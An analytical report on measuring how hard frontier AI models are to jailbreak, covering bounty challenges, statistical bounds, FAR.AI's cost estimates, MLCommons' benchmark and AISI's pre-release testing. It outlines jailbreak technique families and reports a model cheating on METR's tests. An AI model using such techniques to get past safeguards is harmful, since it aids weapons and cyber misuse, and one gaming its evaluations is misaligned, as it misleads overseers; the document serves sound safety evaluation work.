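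From February 3 to 10, 2025, members of the public could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, the subject the improved classifiers covered. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, sending more than 300,000 messages and spending roughly 3,700 hours. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

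Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. The Decoder (2025) reported that Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on February 9 that someone had passed every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic announced that one participant had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline-universal one. The winners, whom HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts as four teams, shared $55,000.

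The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a would-be poisoner would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With a real product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed any weaknesses they found.

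The second system may well have been much weaker than the first, since a system that refuses nearly half of all requests is easier to defend. But the test results alone don't prove it. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break, its testers would still have had about a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

### The tests of Fable 5 before its launch

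Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 said that an external bug bounty on cyberattacks had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card, the technical document published with the model, shows that testers spent these hours attacking a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They were taking part in a public competition that Anthropic ran with the security firm Gray Swan. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours, and had found two narrow jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

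Using Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 was reasonable up to a point. In the 2024 trial, classifiers stopped many more attacks than the model's refusal training did. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, about 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safeguards, 14 per cent against one with refusal training alone, and 0.5 per cent once classifiers were added. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same cybersecurity classifier but different probes. A probe is a small detector, trained separately for each model, that reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The classifier examines only those exchanges, so Fable 5's probe could have let through attacks that Opus 4.8's would have caught.

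A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. By the rule of three, the success rate was probably below one in 667. If each submission took about as long as an attempt in the public competition, all 2,000 took only about 20 hours in total. The submissions could have taken longer, and the participants may have been more skilled, but this is much less evidence than the launch post's 1,000 hours would suggest.

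Anthropic lists other weaknesses in the results. Participants couldn't access the model through code, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule kept the private competition small. Real attackers might have an advantage in all these respects. However, the failures are more informative because Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failed attempt was more likely to reflect the safeguards than a lack of skill in the model.

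An automated attacker that Anthropic built had some of the freedom the participants lacked, since it could exchange up to 400 messages with the target and backtrack whenever it was blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not consider the 5 per cent a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The comparison is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are stronger than its predecessors', but it can't show how well they would work against a person with a new idea.

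Anthropic also brought in outside testers, most of whom again worked on the Opus 4.8 stand-in. Trajectory Labs found a way to make it exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five more days on AISI's method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed, and a firm called ALICE could not get any of the set tasks completed. Another partner tested Fable 5 with 30 published jailbreaks, none of which worked on single harmful requests. AISI made partial progress in its short first round.

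Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. These results support that claim reasonably well.

The rule of three gives the following ceilings for the trials. The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak, so its ceiling uses about 4.7 instead of 3 in the formula.

| Trial | Approximate hours | Universal jailbreaks found | 95% ceiling on the rate |
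|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, 2024 | 4,720 | 0 | one per 1,570 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | one per 780 hours |
| Classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 | 0 | one per 580 hours |
| Opus 4.8 as stand-in for Fable 5, public competition | 1,000 | 0 | one per 333 hours |
| Fable 5, private competition | 20 (a guess from the number of submissions) | 0 | one per 7 hours |

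Fable 5 has the worst ceiling, although its safeguards may be the strongest of the five. When testers find nothing, the ceiling depends only on how long they looked, so we can't use it to rank models.

The ceilings also mean little unless the testers would have counted the right things as successes. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic disputed it, telling SecurityWeek that some of the published answers had not come from the model and that the others contained only general information that was already public. If that is accurate, a sensible tester would have recorded no success, but a stricter definition of success also makes it easier to report that nobody has found a jailbreak.

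### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

Software testers can learn from a search that finds no serious fault by looking at how often it still turns up something new. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised this method during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

A birdwatcher who has recorded 1,000 birds might have seen five species only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. In general,

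U ≈ f₁ / n

where *n* is the number of observations, *f₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and *U* is the chance that the next observation is of a kind not seen before. Kinds that have turned up only once are a sign that there are others just as rare that have not turned up yet. If the birdwatcher has seen every species many times, few are likely to be missing.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzing, the automated testing of software with many generated inputs. The species are the different paths an input can take through a program. In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on a widely used image-processing library in 12 hours. 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about one in 142,000. After 24 hours, that chance was about one in 1.3 million. By then the fuzzer had not crashed the program. A crash would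 have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input would cause one could be no greater than the chance of finding a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using the estimate as an upper bound in this way when a test campaign has exposed no error.

That bound is looser than the rule of three, which would put the chance of a crash after 12 hours below one in 21 million. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that such bounds tend to be loose because an input that reveals a bug is only one of the many inputs that might reach new code. Good-Turing has the advantage of showing whether new discoveries are becoming rarer.

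This could help an overseer compare two bounties that both report no universal jailbreak. In a hypothetical case, each bounty received 100,000 attempts, and reviewers sorted every partial success by technique. In the first bounty, 40 techniques appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next attempt would reveal a new technique was about one in 2,500. In the second, only two techniques appeared exactly once, so the chance was about one in 50,000. The first bounty's testers were still finding new techniques when they stopped, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is less reassuring.

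To make this comparison, a developer would have to keep records of partial successes, and the answer would depend on how finely the reviewers divided the techniques. Paid bounty reports would be a poor source. If a bounty rewards only the first person to report each technique, nearly every technique will appear once in those reports, however many people found it.

A harder problem is that the estimate applies only to the kinds of input the tester can generate. Böhme makes this point about fuzzers, but it applies equally to people. An English-only bounty could find every technique that works in English and still provide no evidence about attacks in other languages. A search that adapts as it runs can also make the forecasts wrong. Ten minutes into the image-library test, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7 per cent of the program's statements after 15 minutes. It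 actually ran 83.3 per cent because it had adapted its search. Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate overall in tests on six programs, but human attackers can change tactics far more abruptly than a fuzzer.

### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth try, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from failed prompts by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one try. Two prompts that both failed in an ordinary test might have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

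Small probabilities add up when there are many prompts. If *n* prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds when each is tried once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If an attacker tries 10,000 prompts that each independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63 per cent, even though the attacker could not rely on any single prompt.

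Much of the danger usually lies in the few most effective prompts, and a small test will probably miss the best ones. Jones and colleagues found that the effectiveness of the best prompts grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, then for large *n*

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where *C* and *k* are constants. The researchers estimate them by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after transforming the numbers so that the relationship becomes straight.

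For instance, suppose that the best prompt in 100 works one time in 10,000, and the best in 1,000 works one time in 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by three-quarters, giving 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about 2 per cent of the time, and an attacker who repeated it 50 times would expect about one success. A test of 1,000 prompts, each tried once, could easily have found nothing.

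The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model seem safer than it is. Most of the tests measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes less work than checking whether an answer is useful. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases when the best prompt would work more than half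 the time.

An error by a factor of ten is large, but without a forecast an overseer might know only that 900 prompts failed. The more serious limitation is that the forecasts cover only more prompts of the same kind. The simulated attackers did not adapt, and the prompts used to check the forecasts came from the same source as those used to make them. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, while widely used models receive billions of requests a day. They suggest running the method on live traffic so a developer could see the highest elicitation probabilities rising before a prompt reliably works. This might give early warning of an attack that improves by small steps, but probably not of one that works the first time someone tries it.

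## Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes

A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish between models that all fail it, so some testers report how much time or money it takes to find the first universal jailbreak. This separates a model that anyone can jailbreak within an hour from one that takes experts a week.

Delay deters some attackers and gives other people time to prepare. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn that AI has a dangerous ability and when criminals can use it cheaply. Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this period, but not indefinitely, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly and some developers will protect their models badly.

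### Hours of expert work

AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading models released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for the older model, because a public attack they already knew about worked. They had to develop their own attack for the newer one, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The newer model was clearly better defended, but the seven hours measured how long an expert took to invent an attack, while the ten minutes measured only how long it took to find and apply someone else's. A novice starting from nothing would probably have needed far more than seven hours.

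Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Jailbreak times for recent models from different developers ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A claim that a model "takes five hours to jailbreak" is therefore incomplete without the type of request tested.

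Overseers can't use a model's capability to estimate the effort needed to jailbreak it, because AISI found only a very weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each new model therefore needs its own test, even if its predecessor was well defended.

Few later figures for effort exist. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, estimated in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a determined expert now needs weeks to jailbreak OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. This is an informed impression, not the result of a timed test. He also said that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak a leading open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can download.

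For the newest models, we mostly have success rates instead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single attempt to get past safeguards against chemical weapons requests has a 5.7 per cent chance of success on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on Astra. But attempts that use similar methods tend to fail together, and one success is not a universal jailbreak, so we can't convert these rates into hours or dollars.

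### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one that works.

The researchers started with 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some reframe a harmful request, for example by putting it in a story. Others disguise the text, add false claims of authority or follow up the model's first answer. The researchers adapted these techniques instead of copying published prompts, because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, called variants. Software picked 1,000 variants largely at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All 1,500 were static attacks, which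 means they were fixed in advance.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that did not mention a harmful purpose, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half made the harmful purpose obvious. To check that the models would normally refuse, the researchers also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

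Trying every variant on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. The early stages probably discarded few good variants, because one that works on 75 per cent of requests has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding on at least four of the first eight.

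| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants | Average spend per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The red-teamer had not tailored the 500 variants to any particular model, yet 77 per cent of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46 per cent for Gemini. Expertise mostly made attacks work better in the domains where random ones already worked. The ten pairings of these two models with the five domains ranked nearly the same by random success as by expert success (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). A low-effort random search may therefore be a good way to find the domains that need better protection, at least for models with weak safeguards.

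Grok and Gemini had poor results except in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. This is probably because both developers had put a filter in front of the model for biology and had much less in place for other domains. Even without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97 per cent of the biological requests before the model answered, and Grok's blocked more than 80 per cent, but neither blocked any cyber requests. Fable 5's service blocked every request in every domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked under 3 per cent of the chemical requests before the model answered, yet the model withstood every chemical attack, so a filter of this kind isn't the only defence that can work.

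FAR.AI's ranking doesn't account for how much such blocking hinders ordinary users. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model.

The researchers also tested three earlier models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In biology, experts built ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

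FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, claims more than these results show when it describes a $58 attack on Grok that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that passed in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Errors in the grading

The researchers could not read several hundred thousand answers, so a smaller AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded them. It scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. To count as a success, an answer had to pass on all three. This guards against a common mistake in older studies, which was to count an answer as a success if it began agreeably, even if it contained nothing harmful.

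To check the automated evaluator's grading, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers. After they reviewed the disagreements, the evaluator matched the human labels 89 per cent of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the actual successes.

These errors make the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found more believable than its failures to find any. A variant that never worked would have been credited with only one or two successes in 72 requests, far below the 54 it needed, unless its style consistently fooled the evaluator. But if the evaluator missed successes at the usual rate, a variant that worked on 90 per cent of requests would have scored only about 69 per cent on average and would probably have failed the last stage.

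The evaluator did even worse in biology, where it missed a third of the real successes. If it missed them evenly across jailbreaks, even a perfect jailbreak would have scored only about 67 per cent on average. The errors can't be quite that even, since the evaluator counted ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Perhaps the best jailbreaks get fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Still, an overseer should be cautious about the finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini had no universal jailbreaks in biology.

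Timm and colleagues argue that the successful jailbreaks the evaluator missed don't change the comparison between models. This is convincing for Grok and Gemini, where the evaluator had similar error rates. But the researchers found no real successes in the 200 answers they checked from the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so they couldn't measure how often the evaluator would miss one. They also didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate, which affects how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

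### What the dollar figures mean

The averages of $58 and $278 are simply what the researchers spent on testing a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They work out at about $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, and ten near-copies of the same idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who tests variants one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is

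Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × r

where *c* is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each variant on eight requests, and a share *s* of variants do well enough to go on to a full test of 103. The square brackets therefore contain the average number of attempts per variant. The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. It is large enough to detect a variant that works 85 per cent of the time with 80 per cent probability, while accepting one that works only 75 per cent of the time no more than 5 per cent of the time.

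*V* is the number of variants tested, and *W* is the sum of their individual chances of passing both the short test and the full one. If 1,000 variants have chances that add up to 20, the attacker expects to test 50 variants to find one that passes. *r* corrects for near-copies. It is 1 if the successful variants use entirely different techniques and rises as their techniques overlap. Two variants that use five techniques between them and share three have an overlap of three-fifths.

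For example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 5 per cent of variants pass the short test, and *r* is 2. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per variant on average, so the expected cost is $0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2, or $25.50.

With the real data, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without the short test, Grok's median cost across the domains rises from $164 to $925. The choice of method also has a large effect. For Grok in cyberattacks, the launch post uses the simple average and gives $24, while the formula gives $206. Cyberattacks are Grok's weakest domain by the average, but the most expensive by the formula of the four domains where the search succeeded. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the researchers used, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

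When no variant works, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite cost. In that case, FAR.AI used the rule of three to set *W* to about 3, which gives "over $14,200" for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is a statistical lower bound for one search method, and it would have roughly doubled if FAR.AI had tried twice as many variants and still found nothing. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 figure in biology, so it doesn't show which of these models is better defended there.

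Timm and colleagues go too far when they write that they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. Their formula estimates an average cost, and some attackers will be lucky and spend less. If three variants in every 1,000 worked, which is about the highest rate consistent with the test result, about 63 per cent of attackers using this method would spend less than the average to find one.

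The number of working variants could also be large. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random draws puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the share that work at three in 1,000, or about 300,000 of the 100 million possible variants. The failure of the 500 expert-built variants makes a number that large much less likely, since variants like them worked far more often than random ones on Grok and Gemini. But the red-teamer chose those 500 deliberately, so we can't use the rule of three to generalise from them to the other 100 million.

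FAR.AI says that its dollar figures are not prices anyone would pay on a market, but newspaper readers may take them that way. Antipov (2026) reported on the leaderboard under the headline *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"). The $58 covers the queries needed to find a way past Grok's safeguards in some domain, which might not be the nuclear one, and a person with a working jailbreak would still be a very long way from a bomb.

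### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the same set of techniques to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these jailbreaks can reliably get it to give practical help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. The standard covers only static attacks. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet it with defences that their competitors already use and have described publicly, such as filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it replies.

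Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards. It means someone with modest resources can find a reusable jailbreak by combining familiar techniques, and that the developer has not matched what other developers have done. FAR.AI suggests governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, which seems reasonable for a model that handles dangerous subjects.

Passing is much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both withstood all 1,500 variants, but Anthropic's adaptive automated attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. The attacker's hacking tasks differed from FAR.AI's requests, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that two models can pass the same static test and still differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker that learns from each refusal. Passing will also become less informative if developers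 train their models against these particular techniques without improving their defences generally.

Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, objected that some jailbreaks are more serious than others, so the results don't give a full picture of how safe Gemini is. He is right that a count of jailbreaks does not measure harm. The specialists who reviewed the technical requests also disagreed about some of the chemical and explosives questions, which can have legitimate uses.

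But the objection doesn't explain why Gemini's safeguards failed when those of two competitors didn't. Without a jailbreak, Gemini refused or failed to usefully answer 359 of the 360 requests, and when the researchers asked it to classify them, it labelled or blocked every one as harmful. If Google thinks some of these requests are safe to answer, Gemini's safeguards don't reflect that view.

FAR.AI's main argument is that someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Gemini or Grok, so the public is only as safe as the least protected capable model allows. On this argument, whether Gemini had 18 universal jailbreaks or 231 matters little, since an attacker needs only one. How much that jailbreak helps the attacker does matter, and developers disagree about how to judge this. Gleave said that one company had dismissed a jailbreak that FAR.AI considered highly severe as "not on our roadmap", while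 another treated the same kind of output as a top priority. This supports Shah's point that severity matters, but it is also a reason not to let each company rate the severity of its own jailbreaks.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops standard tests for AI, measures how much a set of known jailbreaks weakens a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, including hate, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. They sent each request plainly and then in versions altered by jailbreaks, always as a single message. The result is the Resilience Gap:

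Resilience Gap = safe answers without a jailbreak − safe answers with a jailbreak

Across the eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent of all answers when the researchers asked plainly to 18.65 per cent when they used jailbreaks, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure is a simple average of the models, the five larger ones must have had an average gap of about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests.

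A negative gap may mean that the model recognises jailbreaks and becomes more careful, that it didn't understand the altered request, or that the grading was wrong. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. Their automated evaluator tended to label safe answers as unsafe, which is the opposite of the main error in FAR.AI's test.

The gap can also make a dangerous model look good. Suppose one model's unsafe answers rise from 2 to 10 per cent under attack and another's from 30 to 33 per cent. The second has the smaller gap, but an attacker would get more than three times as many unsafe answers from it. Overseers should therefore ask for both percentages as well as the gap. The percentages still don't show how often a model gives unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests, because the researchers chose requests that most models in an earlier trial had handled safely but at least two had not.

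MLCommons withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test without making them safer. It also withholds each model's results for individual categories of harm, partly because the evaluator makes too many errors to give reliable margins of error at that level. Authorised auditors can examine the full records. This is a sensible compromise, but a hospital choosing between two of the models can't tell from the published results which is more likely to give dangerous advice about self-harm.

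Maple and colleagues point out that FAR.AI's choice of domains leaves out hate, self-harm and non-violent crime, which matter to many businesses. Their own benchmark is less useful to an overseer worried about catastrophic misuse. It doesn't measure how long a jailbreak would take, and it includes no closed models such as Fable 5 or Gemini, partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. Determined attackers can strip the refusals from open-weight models, so those models' resistance to single prompts mainly protects against casual misuse.

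### Where effort figures mislead

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with the best results. An attacker targeting either model would probably not draw variants at random until their budget ran out.

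Longer conversations can also change the result. FAR.AI included some follow-up messages in its variants, but wrote them in advance. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compared success rates for single messages and for conversations. The rates differed by as much as 55 percentage points, for Gemini 3 Pro, and conversations raised the rate for some models and lowered it for others. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain why some models did better in conversations.

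The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, including its collection of techniques, the software that combines them, and an evaluator that recognises useful answers. A criminal without these would have to build them or judge the answers personally, which could cost much more than the queries. The formula also leaves out account bans, although somebody who sends thousands of requests about weapons may well lose their account. Clymer and colleagues' method adds time for bans. Gleave thinks bans currently add little because attackers can buy new accounts from resellers, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit to make replacing an account more expensive.

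Some of these omissions raise the estimate and others lower it, so nobody can tell whether $278 is too high or too low for a real attacker. They affect the comparison between models less, because all the models were tested with the same variants and under the same assumptions.

Once a jailbreak is published, other people can use it with almost no effort, sometimes even on the developer's next model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time in every domain tested. Whoever devised the jailbreak may have spent days on it, but by the time DeepSeek released the new model, an attacker only had to copy and paste it.

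## What independent testers add

When a developer tests its own safeguards, it chooses the attacks, grades the answers and decides what to publish. Its testers are also likely to share their colleagues' assumptions about where an attack would come from. An outside tester may find an attack that nobody at the company had thought of, and usually has less reason to play down the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the model family it released in July 2026. The best one it found let an attacker solve 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's testers also attacked GPT-5.6 before its release and found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. An overseer who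 had seen only the automated search results would have trusted the safeguards far too much.

### What a tester needs

Ideally, the tester attacks the same model and safeguards that customers will use. Most of Anthropic's outside testers for Fable 5 instead attacked a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests with safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into full working exploits in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms, used a jailbreak to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw, but that result doesn't establish whether the same jailbreak would have achieved much more on Fable 5 or been stopped by Fable 5's own detectors.

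Test results also depend on how long testers keep trying. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its jailbreak to the launch safeguards. If it had stopped after two, it would have reported that the safeguards withstood the attack.

Testers find more when they know how the safeguards work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy that system enforces, and how the classifiers had labelled each message. Real attackers see none of this, so they would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. But a failed attack is much better evidence for the safeguards if the attacker had this information.

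The tester also has to know what the safeguards should block. Anthropic has published four categories of use for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The classifiers should stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but Anthropic treats finding ones they can as low-risk and often allows it. So a tester who gets Fable 5 to find a vulnerability has to try the same task on those models before recording a serious failure.

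If testers can't publish, outsiders depend on the developer's summary, which may mix the testers' findings with the developer's interpretation. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, cheated unusually often in METR's tests, so it did not consider its main measurement robust. OpenAI's summary of this work adds OpenAI's own view that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence. Readers can separate that view from METR's findings because METR published its full report.

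Testers also need another attempt after the developer has made repairs. With GPT-5.5, AISI never got a usable one before the launch.

### Six hours on GPT-5.5

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave AISI access to the model and a set of malicious cybersecurity requests that its safeguards should have blocked. AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak obtained prohibited help with every request, including in long, multi-step tasks where the model uses tools. AISI also published the result, so the finding does not rest on OpenAI's summary alone. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder both reported it from AISI's account.

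Because OpenAI supplied the requests, it could hardly object that they were harmless or that its policy allowed them. A developer that supplies the requests can pick ones its safeguards handle well, but GPT-5.5's safeguards clearly failed anyway.

OpenAI does not say how many requests there were, and the number affects how widely we can expect the jailbreak to work. By the rule of three, if there were 20, we could be 95 per cent confident that the jailbreak works on at least about 85 per cent of similar requests. With 100, that share would rise to about 97 per cent. Even a short test can therefore be conclusive if it finds a jailbreak.

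OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. A basic check would probably have been quick, since AISI only needed to see whether the jailbreak it already had still worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

The system card does say that the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from "these campaigns". That phrase refers to separate campaigns by other outside red-teamers, but a hurried reader could easily assume that it includes AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI says only that it made updates after AISI's finding, without saying whether they worked. They may well have worked, but an overseer should count them as an unverified fix.

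### GPT-5.6 and the value of repeated rounds

AISI was able to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards again after OpenAI improved them in response to the jailbreaks AISI had reported. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, including some that got the model to carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. GPT-5.6 had different safeguards from GPT-5.5, so this doesn't prove that the earlier repair failed, but it is a good reason not to assume that a repair works until somebody has attacked it.

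For this release, OpenAI added detectors similar to Fable 5's probes to Sol and Terra, the two stronger models in the family. If the detectors pick up signs of a dangerous answer, the system pauses while a separate check determines whether to block the rest. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and continued testing during it.

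Four private firms also attacked the safeguards, over more than a month. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It is more cautious about AISI's findings, saying that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

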